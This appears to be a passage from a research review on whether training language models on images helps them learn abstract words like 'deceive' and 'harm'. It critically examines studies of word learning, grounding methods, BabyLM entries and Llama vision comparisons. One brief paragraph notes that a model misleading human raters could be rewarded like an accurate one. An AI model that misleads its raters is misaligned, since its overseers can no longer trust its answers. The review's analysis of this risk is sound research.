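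Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate 4,442 words on scales that psychologists use with people. Both models' ratings of how pleasant or unpleasant a word is correlated with human ratings at over 0.90. For ratings of how strongly people experience a thing by sight, the correlation was only 0.27 for GPT-3.5, which learned from text, but 0.76 for GPT-4, which also learned from images. GPT-4 improved most on the scales closest to vision, so its training on images is a likely cause. But OpenAI had published little about how else the two models differed, so Xu and colleagues could establish only an association. The pleasantness ratings suggest that text already carries a good deal of information about emotion. If emotion is what grounds abstract words, models may be able to learn some of the grounding for "harm" and "deceive"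 from text.

Word associations learned from text can also explain results that look like visual grounding. Shahmohammadi and colleagues re-examined an experiment by Fritz Günther and others, whose model translated word vectors into image vectors and then chose a picture for words such as "childhood". People preferred the model's picture to a random one more often than chance. For "childhood", they chose between a picture of three children and one of a green plant. A person can do this by naming what is in each picture and picking the name that goes better with "childhood". Shahmohammadi and colleagues found that similarities between words, learned from text alone, explained a large part of people's choices. People would choose a picture of a mask over one of a plant for "deceit" in the same way, and their choice would be weak evidence that anyone, human or machine, had found deceit in the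 picture.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière defend language models more directly in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They separate several senses of "grounding" and argue that the relevant one is reference, meaning that an internal state is about something in the world. They draw two conditions for reference from philosophical theories of how brain states come to represent things. The state must carry information about the thing through a causal chain, and some process must have selected the state because it carried that information. For a language model, the causal chain can run from an event through a person who wrote about it to the training text. Selection can come from later training in which people reward accurate answers. If raters reward a model for correctly telling frauds from honest sales, the activations it uses to tell them apart may come to be about fraud. Mollo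 and Millière conclude that pictures and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of reference.

Their argument depends on what the training selected for. Raters reward answers they believe are accurate, so a model that misleads them gets the same reward as one that is right. The selected activations might therefore be about what persuades raters. A critic could also object that the causal chain through human authors is too indirect, although people can talk about Napoleon when their only link to him is through other people's words.

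### What each theory predicts about adding images

Psychologists built these theories for people, so the predictions below about AI models are inferences. The predictions also assume that captioned photographs can stand in for visual experience. That is a generous assumption, because people see things while moving, pursuing goals and talking to others. Nearly all the theories predict that photographs will clearly improve a model's grasp of "knife" but do little for "intent". They differ more on "harm", and on what would help if photographs don't.

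| Theory | Concrete words such as "knife" | "Deceive", "intent" and "harm" |
|---|---|---|
| Dual coding | Large gain, because images supply the missing second code | Little gain for "deceive" and "intent"; a real gain for visible harm such as burns |
| Context availability | Small gain, because these words already have strong contexts | Gain only where the picture and caption make the situation clear; a good written story should do as well |
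| Perceptual symbols and situated simulation | Large gain for how things look, less for how they feel in the hand | Partial gain from scenes; beliefs and wishes stay missing, and video of whole episodes should help more than single photographs |
| Emotion | Gain from sensory detail | Some gain for "harm" from wounds and frightened faces; less for "deceive"; almost none for "intent" |
| Words as social tools | Moderate gain, because members of the category look alike | Little gain from images; explanation and correction by people should help more |
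| Metaphor | Gain, especially for space, movement and the body | Small indirect gain for "deceive", through a better grasp of seeing and hiding |

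## Does training on images help models learn abstract words?

In experiments that bear on these predictions, researchers trained small models on the same text, gave pictures to only some of them, and compared what the models learned about individual words. The results are easier to interpret after seeing how a model learns words from text alone.

### Learning words from text alone

Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, compared the order in which children and language models learn words. From a standard 651-word checklist on which parents mark the words their child says, they used the 611 words that their models treated as single tokens. They trained four text-only models on books and Wikipedia articles. Two of them, GPT-2 and a one-directional LSTM (an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time), predict each word from the words before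 it. The other two, BERT and a two-directional LSTM, also use the words after it.

A half-trained model can't tell a researcher which words it knows, so Chang and Bergen measured how well it predicted each word in sentences outside its training data. Their measure was surprisal:

surprisal(w) = −log₂ P(w)

where P(w) is the probability that the model gives to the word w in a place where w actually occurs. A probability of one in eight gives a surprisal of 3 bits, and a probability of one in two gives 1 bit. They averaged this over up to 512 occurrences of each word, repeated the measurement at about 200 points during training, and fitted a smooth S-shaped curve to the results. They counted a word as learned once the curve had fallen halfway from the level of random guessing to the lowest surprisal the model ever reached for that word. For example, if guessing gives 15 bits and the model eventually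 reaches 5, it has learned the word when the curve passes 10. For children, the matching point is the age at which half of them say the word.

Chang and Bergen then tried to predict these learning times from five word properties: frequency, concreteness rating, number of letters, word class and the average length of the sentences the word appears in. Children learned concrete words earlier, even after accounting for the other four properties, but concreteness had no significant effect in any of the four models. Frequency alone explained between 91% and 94% of the variation in when the models learned words, but only about 1% in children, who hear words like "the" constantly but say them late. GPT-2 and the one-directional LSTM learned nouns later than verbs and adjectives, whereas children learn nouns first.

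The text models didn't learn concrete words early, as they should have if those words simply appeared in sentences that are easier to learn from. Chang and Bergen therefore conclude that children's advantage with concrete words comes from something outside the text, such as seeing and handling things. For a text model, then, a word is harder to learn if it is rare, but being abstract doesn't make it harder.

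This result has several limitations. The checklist covers the vocabulary of very young children, which includes "walk" and "eat" but not "deceive". Its more frequent words also tend to be less concrete (correlation −0.64), which makes the effects of frequency and concreteness harder to separate. The models' training corpus had 852 million tokens, while a child hears roughly 19 million words in the first four years. Surprisal measures how well a model predicts a word, which is only part of knowing it. A model could predict "lie" after "he told a" long before it links the word to anyone's false belief.

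### Adding pictures

Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023), in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, tested meaning more directly. They built training sets of captioned images from the web, ranging from 4,300 pairs (100,000 tokens of caption text) to 2.1 million pairs (50 million tokens). Some models learned from the captions alone. Others learned from the captions and images together, either by matching whole captions to images, as CLIP does, or by predicting the words of a caption with the image's vector placed before them, as GIT does.

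A caption carries information about what is visible when people use a word and about which other words they use with it (distributional information). To isolate the visual information, Zhuang and colleagues trained another group of models on single words, treating every word in a caption as a separate label for the picture. From "a dog runs on the beach", such a model learns that the picture goes with "dog", "runs" and "beach", but not that dogs run.

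One test compared the models with people's judgments of how related two words are. The usual measure of relatedness in a model is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two words' vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Other tests used linear probes to read out a word's part of speech, a property of the thing it names (such as that elephants are large), or whether two words are synonyms, opposites, or a part and a whole.

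With little training data, the CLIP-style models trained on pictures and single words did better than the text-only models at judging relatedness and predicting facts about things. They did worse on synonyms and opposites, and barely improved on a word-frequency baseline for parts of speech. By 50 million tokens, the text-only models matched or outperformed them on every task.

Giving a model both pictures and full captions hardly helped, though it should have combined the advantages of each. The CLIP-style models did much worse with full captions than with single words. The GIT models' results on pairs of words almost exactly matched those of the text-only models, which suggests that they learned mostly from neighbouring words and made little use of the picture. Flamingo, which feeds images in through cross-attention layers like those of Llama 3.2 Vision, did no better than text-only models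 on nearly all the tests. Changing the image encoder's architecture made little difference, so the encoder doesn't seem to be the main problem.

Pictures helped mainly with concrete words. For the models trained on pictures and single words, a word pair's concreteness was the best predictor of how closely the model's judgment matched people's. For the text-only models, concreteness made no difference, much as in Chang and Bergen's study. On SimVerb-3500, a set of 3,500 verb pairs that people rated for similarity, the models trained on pictures and single words did significantly worse than the text-only ones. They also had trouble with colours. People treat "red" and "blue" as closely related because both are colours, but a model that learns the words from pictures tends to separate them because they look different.

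Zhuang and colleagues suspect that the models did worse on verbs because still images contain little information about actions. If so, the result is weaker evidence about abstract words than it seems, because a video can show an action such as jumping. Video might help less with "deceive", because deception depends on a belief that viewers can't see.

### A better method with the same bias

The text-only models' catching up could mean that text eventually supplies whatever pictures can, or merely that the training methods wasted the pictures. Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2024), in *Lexicon-Level Contrastive Visual-Grounding Improves Language Modeling*, provide evidence for the second explanation. Because single words had learned more from pictures than full captions had, they applied the matching of words to pictures only at the model's first layer, and let each token there draw on no more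 than the two tokens before it. The later layers went on predicting the next word from the whole text. The training loss was

total loss = next-word loss + 0.3 × word–picture matching loss

With this method, pictures improved judgments of relatedness and predictions of facts at every dataset size up to 50 million tokens. The researchers also mixed the captions with ordinary text, either books or conversations with children. Adding pictures then lowered the model's perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between) on further text of the same kind by around 5%.

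The gains still went mostly to concrete words. The model's judgments were closer to human judgments for concrete pairs than for abstract ones, and its next-word predictions improved more for concrete words. On SimVerb-3500 it performed about the same as a text-only model, so the better method had removed the damage to verbs without producing a benefit. Zhuang and colleagues point out that a model with fully human word meanings shouldn't have this bias toward concrete words, and suggest that abstract words may need another learning mechanism or training data closer to what adults experience.

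### Can pictures of concrete things improve abstract words?

In 2014, Felix Hill and Anna Korhonen found that perceptual information improves a word's representation more when the word is more concrete. In 2015, Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues built a model that received images for a limited set of words and could spread the visual information to other words through text. In 2021, Sandro Pezzelle and colleagues raised the concern that training with images makes models worse at abstract concepts.

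Shahmohammadi and colleagues claim, in contrast, that images improve abstract words as well. They rely on indirect grounding, the idea that concrete words connect to perception directly, while abstract words connect to it through their relations to concrete ones. Their method begins with finished word vectors, called embeddings, which other researchers had already computed from very large text collections. A single table of numbers, M, converts the text vector t of any word into a grounded vector g:

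g = t·M

To learn M, they used about 118,000 photographs with five captions each. M converted each word vector in a caption, and an LSTM processed the converted vectors in order. Training adjusted M and the LSTM so that the LSTM's final output matched the photograph's vector, while the original word vectors and the image encoder stayed fixed. The researchers then discarded the LSTM and applied M to two million words, most of which never appeared in a caption.

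An invented example shows how this can change a word that has no picture. Suppose word vectors have just two entries, the first for a word's topic and the second for the kind of thing it means. Let "deceive" be (3, 1), "lawsuit" (3, 0) and "mislead" (1, 1). "Deceive" is then closer to "lawsuit", with a cosine similarity of 0.95, than to "mislead", at 0.89. Now suppose that training on captions about dogs and kitchens leads M to divide the first entry by three, because topic is a poor guide to what things look like. "Deceive" becomes (1, 1), "lawsuit" (1, 0) and "mislead" (⅓, 1). The similarity to "lawsuit" drops to 0.71 and the similarity to "mislead" stays at 0.89, so "mislead" is now the closer word, as people would judge it to be.

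Shahmohammadi and colleagues observed something similar. Before grounding, a word's nearest neighbours included words that merely occur with it, such as "many" for "people". Afterwards, they were more often words with a similar meaning. But in the example, M improved the vector for "deceive" without receiving any information about deception. It corrected a general fault in how the vectors represented similarity and added nothing about what deception looks like.

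On SimLex-999, a set of 999 word pairs rated for similarity, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.43 to 0.55 for the most abstract quarter of the pairs and by more, from 0.40 to 0.59, for the most concrete quarter. When Shahmohammadi and colleagues then pooled 8,936 pairs from six collections, however, highly abstract pairs, such as "belief" and "purpose", gained the most.

The pooled result seems to contradict Zhuang's findings, but it depends heavily on where the pairs came from. Most of the highly abstract pairs came from SimVerb-3500, the verb set on which Zhuang's models fell behind when trained on pictures and single words. Most of the highly concrete pairs came from MEN, a collection compiled from image labels. The text vectors already correlated with human ratings at 0.81 on MEN but only 0.28 on SimVerb-3500, so scores on the verbs had far more room to improve.

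Shahmohammadi and colleagues also tried other starting vectors and other ways of learning M. The table shows some of the resulting correlations with human ratings. GloVe and fastText are widely used sets of text embeddings, and fastText also uses the parts of words.

| Word vectors | SimVerb-3500 (verbs) | SimLex-999 (mixed) |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, text only | 0.283 | 0.408 |
| GloVe, grounded with whole captions | 0.385 | 0.526 |
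| GloVe, grounded word by word | 0.071 | 0.015 |
| fastText, text only | 0.378 | 0.471 |
| fastText, grounded with whole captions | 0.396 | 0.496 |

FastText without pictures does nearly as well on verbs as GloVe does with them, and adding pictures raises fastText's score by only 0.018. If the photographs contained information about verbs that text lacks, fastText should have gained more. Most of GloVe's improvement on verbs therefore seems to come from fixing a weakness that better text vectors don't have. This can't be the whole explanation, because grounded GloVe beats both versions of fastText on SimLex-999.

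Part of the disagreement with Zhuang arises because Shahmohammadi and colleagues started from pretrained text embeddings. These embeddings already contain a good deal of information about verbs, learned from a huge amount of text, and a gentle adjustment can preserve it. Zhuang's single-word models were trained from scratch and could learn about verbs only from still pictures. But starting from pretrained embeddings is not enough to preserve the information about verbs. When Shahmohammadi and colleagues matched each word to the picture separately, the version closest to Zhuang's single-word labels, the correlation for verbs fell to 0.071. The benefit appeared only when M was fitted to whole captions.

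The results also depended on how much the images could change the word vectors. M is linear, so it can stretch, shrink and rotate the space of word vectors but not bend it. Replacing M with two layers that could bend the space raised the correlation for the most concrete quarter of SimLex-999 from 0.59 to 0.65 and lowered it for the most abstract quarter from 0.55 to 0.50. An earlier system, Picturebook, went further and built each word's vector from image search results for that word. Its correlation was 0.61 for the most concrete words but only 0.14 for the most abstract. Combining Picturebook's vectors with GloVe's gave a lower correlation for the abstract words than using GloVe alone.

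A useful control would be to train M on captions paired with the wrong photographs. If similarity judgments about abstract words improved just as much, the benefit would come from reshaping the vectors or from the text of the captions. Until someone runs that test, indirect grounding remains a plausible way for pictures to improve these judgments, but there is little evidence that it helps a model learn what abstract words refer to.

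### Results from the BabyLM challenge

BabyLM is a yearly competition to train language models on at most 100 million words, which is closer than usual to the amount a child hears. In 2024 and 2025 it had a track for models that also learn from images. *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (2025) describes the track's data as 50 million words of ordinary text plus pictures whose captions bring the total to 100 million words.

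No 2024 entry in the image track beat the organisers' baseline models. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) concludes that visual input has not reliably improved language performance in either year and can lower grammar scores. Bylinina describes the track as now abandoned.

The poor grammar may come from the captions rather than the images. Captions are short and repetitive, so a model that uses half its word budget on them gets less practice with normal sentences. In *Loop Before You Leap*, a control model trained without images, but with the same batching as the multimodal model, scored 5.71 points below the original text-only model. That drop combines the effects of different text and different batching. Comparisons that add images and captions together can therefore make images look worse than they are.

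Ganescu, Salhan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking to Learn*, built a model for the 2025 track that sets the balance between text and image separately for every token:

h = g × (text vector) + (1 − g) × (vector that includes the image)

The model learns to set the gate, g, between 0 and 1. On average, g was 0.34 for very concrete words, 0.47 for moderately abstract words and 0.43 for very abstract ones, whereas it should be close to 1 for abstract words if pictures are useless for them. A word's part of speech mattered more than its concreteness, which correlated only weakly with g (−0.14). The model therefore used the image for abstract words too, but this doesn't show that the image helped. A version without the gate did slightly better on grammar.

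Ganescu and colleagues also tried Zhuang's 2024 method of matching words to pictures at an early layer, but it lowered their score on the main grammar test from 74.3% to 70.3%. Their explanations include having only one vector per picture from the competition, having to use small batches, and making too few passes through the data (ten). Whatever the reason, the method's benefits do not carry over easily to a new setting.

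### Pictures first, then text

*Augustinian BabyLM* (Bylinina, 2026) reversed the order that Shahmohammadi and colleagues used. A language model normally starts with a random vector for each word. To get the starting vector for "banana", for example, Bylinina instead ran every image region that people had labelled "banana" through an image encoder that had never processed text, and averaged the results. The model then trained only on text, about 10 million words. Only a tenth of the distinct words in the text label an image region, and most of these are concrete, but they are common enough to make up 85% of the text.

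The picture-based start improved knowledge of what objects are like, such as that bananas are yellow, by 1.3 percentage points on average, with gains for all nine combinations of vocabulary size and image encoder. Results on a broader test of world knowledge were more mixed. Scores rose by 6.5 points on questions about number, 2.2 on materials and 0.3 on social relations, but fell by 0.8 on social interactions and 1.4 on social properties. The social questions are the closest that any of these benchmarks comes to testing intent and deception, and they showed no overall gain. This is weak evidence because models of this size score close to chance on the test. Ganescu and colleagues also found that for 13% of its questions, neither of the concepts being tested appeared in their training data.

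Bylinina also reports that pictures helped the model predict missing function words such as "the" and "every". These words occur in the labels of image regions, so they received picture-based vectors too. The model improved in all three training runs, giving the right word about 8% more probability on average, but the improvement did not show up on any benchmark. The pictures may have helped because words that label similar pictures also tend to occur in similar phrases, which would give the model early information about how people use a word. That would help it predict "every" without grounding the word's meaning in anything visible.

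Word frequency makes even the results for concrete words hard to interpret. On Bylinina's test of knowledge of colour, material, size and shape, the model that started with picture-based word vectors scored two to three points higher. But the words with pictures were also the frequent ones. When Bylinina compared words of similar frequency, pairs of nouns with picture-based vectors gained about as much as pairs without them, so the advantage could not be traced to the pictured words.

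Speech models have a similar bias. *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding* (2025) compared speech and text models with versions also trained on images, and measured how clearly their representations of words formed groups. Concrete words generally formed clearer groups than abstract ones, and the difference was generally larger in the models trained on images. The study attributes this to image captions consisting mostly of words for concrete things.

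### Learning from video

Captioned photographs differ greatly from what a child experiences. Videos from cameras on children's heads come closer, and they show actions as well as objects. An early model trained on 61 hours of one child's video learned to match words with objects, and *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) obtained similar results by training separate models on the recordings of three children.

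In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) used 2,441 hours of video from 48 children to train models to match each utterance with a frame recorded at the same moment. The best model picked the right photograph for a common object from four options 81.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Its image encoder had already been trained on 1.7 billion internet pictures. Models whose encoders were trained only on the children's videos performed far worse.

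People in the recordings also seldom talked about what was in view. Google's Gemini model classified only 10% of the frames as showing something the speaker was referring to, and a comparison with human judgments suggests that the true share is about 16%. Training on just the frames Gemini picked out raised accuracy to 88.8%. If most of what adults say to toddlers, who are learning words like "ball", doesn't refer to a visible object, then speech containing "promise" or "pretend" presumably refers to something visible even less often.

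Frank and colleagues compared their model with a simple text-only model trained on the same utterances. For pairs of nouns, the similarities learned through pictures correlated with human judgments at 0.31, and those learned from neighbouring words at 0.45. The pictures still contributed something that the text had not. The correlations were much lower when the researchers included all words instead of just nouns. They limited their claims to concrete nouns because children probably need more help from language to learn verbs.

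*EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder condition, with no outside pictures or text. The researchers trained two kinds of VLM on 863 hours of video from an earlier version of the same collection. On a test of words and grammar where guessing gives 50%, the models scored 53.6% and 50.5%. Similar models trained on a comparable amount of captioned photographs scored 66.5% and 61.9%. Those scores depended on the captions matching the photographs, because they fell steadily to chance as the researchers mismatched more of the captions.

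Lin and colleagues also tested each model's text component on language alone, before and after training with images. At best, the scores stayed level. With captioned photographs, the CLIP-style model went from 76.2% to 76.4%, a difference within the noise, and the LLaVA-style model fell from 65.1% to 58.1%. Training on video has so far not improved models' language performance either.

### Does the pattern hold for larger models?

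The experiments that trained models from scratch with and without images all used 100 million words or fewer. Current large models train on many thousands of times more, so applying these results to them is an extrapolation. Comparisons of finished models at that scale usually can't isolate the effect of images, because the models also differ in other parts of their training.

Most of the evidence suggests that pictures help less as models train on more text. In the 2023 experiments, pictures no longer helped by 50 million tokens. Shahmohammadi and colleagues also applied their method to BERT and found that pictures helped only when BERT had learned from a modest amount of text. The 2024 method is an exception because its benefit lasted up to the largest training set. The benefit may continue with more text, but at 50 million tokens it was mainly for concrete nouns, so it gives little reason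 to expect that pictures would help a model learn "intent" when it trains on a trillion tokens.

### What follows for "deceive", "intent" and "harm"

Text should help a model learn "deceive" and "intent" more than images do. A photograph of a car sale with a false odometer might have the caption "a woman shows a man a car", whereas a written account would include what the seller knew and wanted, which a model needs to distinguish deceiving someone from being mistaken. A few thousand such accounts would probably teach a model more about deception than a million more captioned photographs.

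It also follows that removing text about fraud or manipulation from the training data could weaken a model's concept of deception, and that adding images would not restore it. This is an inference from averages over hundreds or thousands of words, since the experiments did not examine "deceive" or "intent" individually.

Training on images may well improve a model's representation of harms such as burns and wounds, which captions name, but it will probably help little with harms such as blackmail or the theft of a pension.

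A word's frequency in the training text predicts well when a text model learns it, but doesn't fully explain how well the model understands it. Large models have seen "deceive" many times, so rarity is unlikely to limit their understanding of it. The kinds of deception that people write about may matter more. News reports and crime novels describe forged papers and elaborate swindles, but few people write about a colleague who left an awkward fact out of a report. A model that learns the concept mainly from text may represent forgeries and swindles better than omissions like this.

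## How do vision-language models represent abstract and concrete words internally?

In small models trained from scratch, images help mainly with concrete words. This is harder to test in large models because few researchers can afford to train one both with and without images. Instead, researchers usually compare a VLM with the text model it was built from. Roy and colleagues did this with Meta's Llama models and concluded that training on images makes a model's sensitivity to concreteness more human-like. Meta's account of how it built the models makes this conclusion doubtful.

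### Concreteness in text models

A model can learn from text which words are concrete. *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* asked four language models to rate the concreteness of nouns numerically. It also trained regression probes to predict human concreteness ratings from the last token's activation at each layer. The probes' predictions already correlated strongly with human ratings in the earliest layers, and when the noun stood alone, they stayed accurate through the rest of the network.

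Early layers have done little to combine a word with its context, so much of the information about its concreteness is probably in the vector the model stores for the word itself. Text is a plausible source of this information, since people write about picking up, dropping and painting bicycles but not justice. An axis for concreteness inside a VLM is therefore not evidence of visual grounding unless it differs from the axis in a comparable text model.

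Alper, Fiman and Averbuch-Elor (2023) made an early comparison of this kind in *Is BERT Blind?*, testing the text encoders of CLIP and of FLAVA, another model trained on images and text, against BERT and similar text-only models. They used 14,562 nouns from the collection of Brysbaert and colleagues. For each noun, they computed one vector for a sentence with a gap, such as "I see the …", and another for the same sentence with the noun filled in. The cosine similarity of the two vectors served as the concreteness score, with no training on human ratings. They reasoned that a striking word should change the vector of the whole sentence more.

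The encoders trained with images did better on concreteness and on the typical colours and shapes of things, even against a version of BERT five times the size of CLIP's text encoder. They did worse on language tasks unrelated to appearance. But CLIP was also trained on different text, namely captions, so images were not the only difference. The concreteness score may also reflect CLIP giving little weight to abstract words. In the paper's example, "present" evokes a coherent set of images and "ultimatum" doesn't, so "ultimatum" would seldom help CLIP match a caption to a picture and might barely affect its sentence vector.

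### Four measures on two pairs of Llama models

To isolate the effect of visual training, Roy and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with Llama 3.2 11B Vision, and Llama 3.1 70B with Llama 3.2 90B Vision. They gave both models in each pair the same text prompts, without images, and attributed the differences to visual training.

Roy and colleagues first measured accuracy on 12,260 questions from seven standard tests of school science, reading comprehension, and physical and social common sense. The vision models were more accurate in both pairs, scoring 77.5% against 68.0% in the smaller pair and 85.5% against 78.8% in the larger one. They also scored each question's concreteness by averaging the ratings of its words, and sorted the questions into six bands. The vision models did better in every band, with the largest gap in the most concrete one.

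In the scoring, names missing from the human ratings count as 5, so a question about a treaty may score as concrete because it mentions several signatories. Missing function words count as 0, below the scale's minimum.

One test, PIQA, also distorts the averages. In each question, the model chooses which of two ways of doing a practical task would work, so guessing gives 50%. The smaller text model scored 35.3% and its vision counterpart 71.9%. A score that far below chance suggests the text model often failed to answer in the required form, which is a different problem from not knowing how objects behave. PIQA makes up a twelfth of the questions but accounts for about 3 of the 9.5 points by which the smaller vision model led. Since its questions are about physical objects, they probably fall mostly into the concrete bands and widen the gap there.

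The larger vision model beat its text counterpart by 13.6 points on Social IQA, which asks about people's motives and reactions, but by 1.0 on a general test of common sense and 0.8 on easy science questions. Visual grounding does not easily explain this gap. If pictures had helped by teaching the model about visible things, its scores should not have improved so much more on social questions than on science questions.

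The second measure was how closely words of similar concreteness cluster. Roy and colleagues averaged each word's last-layer activations over all its occurrences, then sorted the words into five bins by rounding their human concreteness ratings to whole numbers. They then used t-SNE, which plots points with thousands of coordinates in two dimensions, and computed the average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between words in the same bin. A lower average should mean a tighter cluster.

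| Concreteness bin | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 11B Vision | Drop | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.2 90B Vision | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most abstract) | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 5 (most concrete) | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.10 |

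Roy and colleagues write that the effect is largest for the most concrete words, but their figures show slightly larger drops for the most abstract words in both pairs. The difference is only 0.01 or 0.02, so both ends of the scale seem to have tightened about equally. Visual grounding doesn't predict this, because photographs should help much less with "justice" than with "bicycle". "Untruthfulness" and "conspirator" fall into bin 2, where the drops were smaller.

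The distances are hard to interpret. T-SNE is designed to keep close neighbours together, but it distorts longer distances and can produce a different map on each run. Cosine distance adds another distortion because it depends only on the angle between two points, measured from the map's origin. For example, the points (1, 1) and (10, 10) are far apart on the map but have a cosine distance of 0, while (0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1) are very close but have a cosine distance of 1. Measuring distances between the original activations, which have 4,096 or 8,192 entries, would avoid the problems with the map.

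The third measure concerns attention. In a self-attention layer, each token draws on itself and the tokens before it, with weights that add up to 1. Attention entropy measures how widely the weights are spread:

H = −Σⱼ aⱼ log₂ aⱼ

where aⱼ is the weight on token j. Suppose a token can draw on four tokens. If the weights are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.20 + 3 × 0.22, or about 0.85 bits. If all four weights are 0.25, it is 4 × 0.5 = 2 bits, the highest possible value for four tokens.

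Roy and colleagues expected abstract words to have higher attention entropy, because the context availability model holds that people need more context to understand abstract words. Concreteness and entropy would then be negatively correlated. Averaged over layers, the correlation was −0.12 for the smaller text model and −0.16 for its vision counterpart, and −0.02 and −0.10 for the larger pair. These correlations are weak, and the strongest accounts for less than 3% of the variation. In 32 of the last 48 layers of the 70B text model, the correlation was positive, so attention tended to be more widely spread for concrete words.

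Entropy also depends on a word's position. The fourth token in a text can reach 2 bits at most, while the sixty-fourth can reach 6. If abstract words tend to come later in the questions, they will have higher entropy for that reason alone. Word frequency could have a similar effect, since some abstract words, such as "although", are very common. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for frequency and suggest comparing concrete and abstract words of similar frequency. Position and frequency are the same for both models in a pair, so they explain the correlation within each model better than the difference between the two.

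For the fourth measure, Roy and colleagues prompted instruction-tuned versions of the two larger models to rate the words in each question for concreteness. They compared the distribution of each model's ratings for a word with the distribution of human ratings, using symmetric KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they overlap less. The divergence averaged 10.1 for the text model and 9.4 for the vision model, so the vision model's ratings were slightly closer to people's.

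Both figures are so high that the models' ratings can hardly have overlapped with the human ones. If 90% of people chose one rating and 10% another, and a model reversed those proportions, the divergence would be only about 1.8 (with natural logarithms). One possible reason is that the prompt asked for ratings from 1 to 7, with decimals, whereas people had rated the words from 1 to 5. Unless the scales were converted, a model's rating of 6.2 for "apple" could not match any human answer.

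Agreement with people also improved as words became more concrete. Divergence from people fell by 1.81 per point of concreteness for the vision model and by 1.05 for the text model. Only the vision model's trend was statistically reliable, but that doesn't establish that the two trends differ.

### Did vision training change the language model?

Meta writes in *Llama 3.2* (2024), the post announcing the vision models, that it "intentionally did not update the language-model parameters" during adapter training. It wanted to keep the text abilities intact so that developers could replace a Llama 3.1 model with its vision counterpart.

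*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, describes the procedure in more detail for a version still under development. Meta trained the image encoder and the cross-attention layers on about 6 billion image–text pairs while keeping the language model frozen. Before fine-tuning on conversations, it replaced the base language model's weights with those of the instruction-tuned text model and froze those too. According to the paper, one advantage of this design is that adding vision is guaranteed not to affect performance on text-only tasks. The released models may differ in details, but Hugging Face's *Mllama* documentation also describes the adapter as separately trained.

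The software appears to bypass the adapter when a prompt has no image, in which case the adapter can't affect how the model processes that prompt. The Hugging Face user AlexHung29629 published a modified copy of the code for these models, *test_mllama_11B_v2.bak / modeling_llama3.py*, that skips every cross-attention layer when there is no image.

If the language weights are identical and no adapter is active, every activation and attention weight should match, apart from rounding, and so should the results of all four measures. Roy and colleagues found differences on all four, so something else must have differed.

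Their layer-by-layer attention results help narrow down the cause. In the first layer, the correlation between concreteness and entropy is −0.20 in all four models. In the second, it is −0.32 for the smaller text model and −0.28 for its vision counterpart, and −0.26 for the larger text model and −0.20 for its vision counterpart. In the design Meta's technical paper describes, the first cross-attention layer comes after the fourth self-attention layer, so even an active adapter could not have changed the second layer. Either the language weights or the inputs must have differed between the text and vision models.

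Instruction tuning is a plausible explanation for the weights. A base model has learned to continue text, and instruction tuning also teaches it to answer in the form the user asks for. Roy and colleagues report using base models for the questions. But another Hugging Face user, aaditya, reported in a discussion thread that the base and instruction-tuned 11B vision models had identical scores on nine medical datasets, down to the decimals. The user acknowledged that this might be a mistake. Meta staff asked for the commands and suggested a different prompt format, but the thread ends without an explanation.

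If the supposed base vision model did contain instruction-tuned weights, Roy and colleagues compared an untuned text model with a tuned vision model. That would explain why the text model did worse than guessing on PIQA, and why the vision model also did better on questions about motives. This explanation is still a hypothesis, and it can't account for the difference in concreteness ratings, because both models in that comparison were instruction-tuned. The ratings could have differed because the software formatted the prompts differently or because the answers were partly random.

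IBM's *Meta Llama 3.2 models now available on watsonx* reports that the vision models slightly outperformed Llama 3.1 in mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. Such small differences can come from test settings, and they are far below the 9.5 points that Roy and colleagues found for the smaller pair.

Anyone with both models could check this by comparing their weights one by one and then running the same tokens through each. If the weights match, vision training did not cause the differences. If the weights differ, instruction tuning on text, images or both may have changed them. Either way, the study doesn't isolate the effect of vision training, and it provides very little evidence about how images affect a model's representation of words.

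### Comparisons in other model families

Roy and colleagues name Qwen and Qwen-VL as a natural next pair. Developers of some other model families do update the language model when they add vision, so visual training can affect how it processes plain text. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) considered only pairs in which researchers have the same language model before and after visual training, which left Qwen-VL, Pixtral and LLaVA. It also required the VLM to do better when a task came as an image than when it came as text, to ensure that the image encoder supplied the necessary information. LLaVA failed this test, so the study concentrated on Qwen 2.5 and Pixtral. It concludes that VLMs fail to use their visual representations when they process text. For example, a model could extract a property of knives from a photograph but not use it when it processes the word "knife".

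Further training can alter a model with or without images, which makes it hard to attribute a change to the images. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (2026) controls for this by comparing two runs from the same Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, one trained on images with text instructions and the other on text instructions alone. Both runs used the same batch size, learning rate and number of steps. A change that appears in both is probably an effect of further training, and a change that appears only in the run with images may come from the images, although the instructions also differed.

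That study links the loss of text ability after vision training to attention sinks, which are tokens (often the first in the text) that receive a large share of the attention regardless of their meaning. Sinks also make attention entropy harder to interpret. In the earlier example, the weight of 0.85 could fall on a sink rather than on an informative word. If training strengthens the sink, entropy falls even though the model has learned nothing new about the word it is processing.

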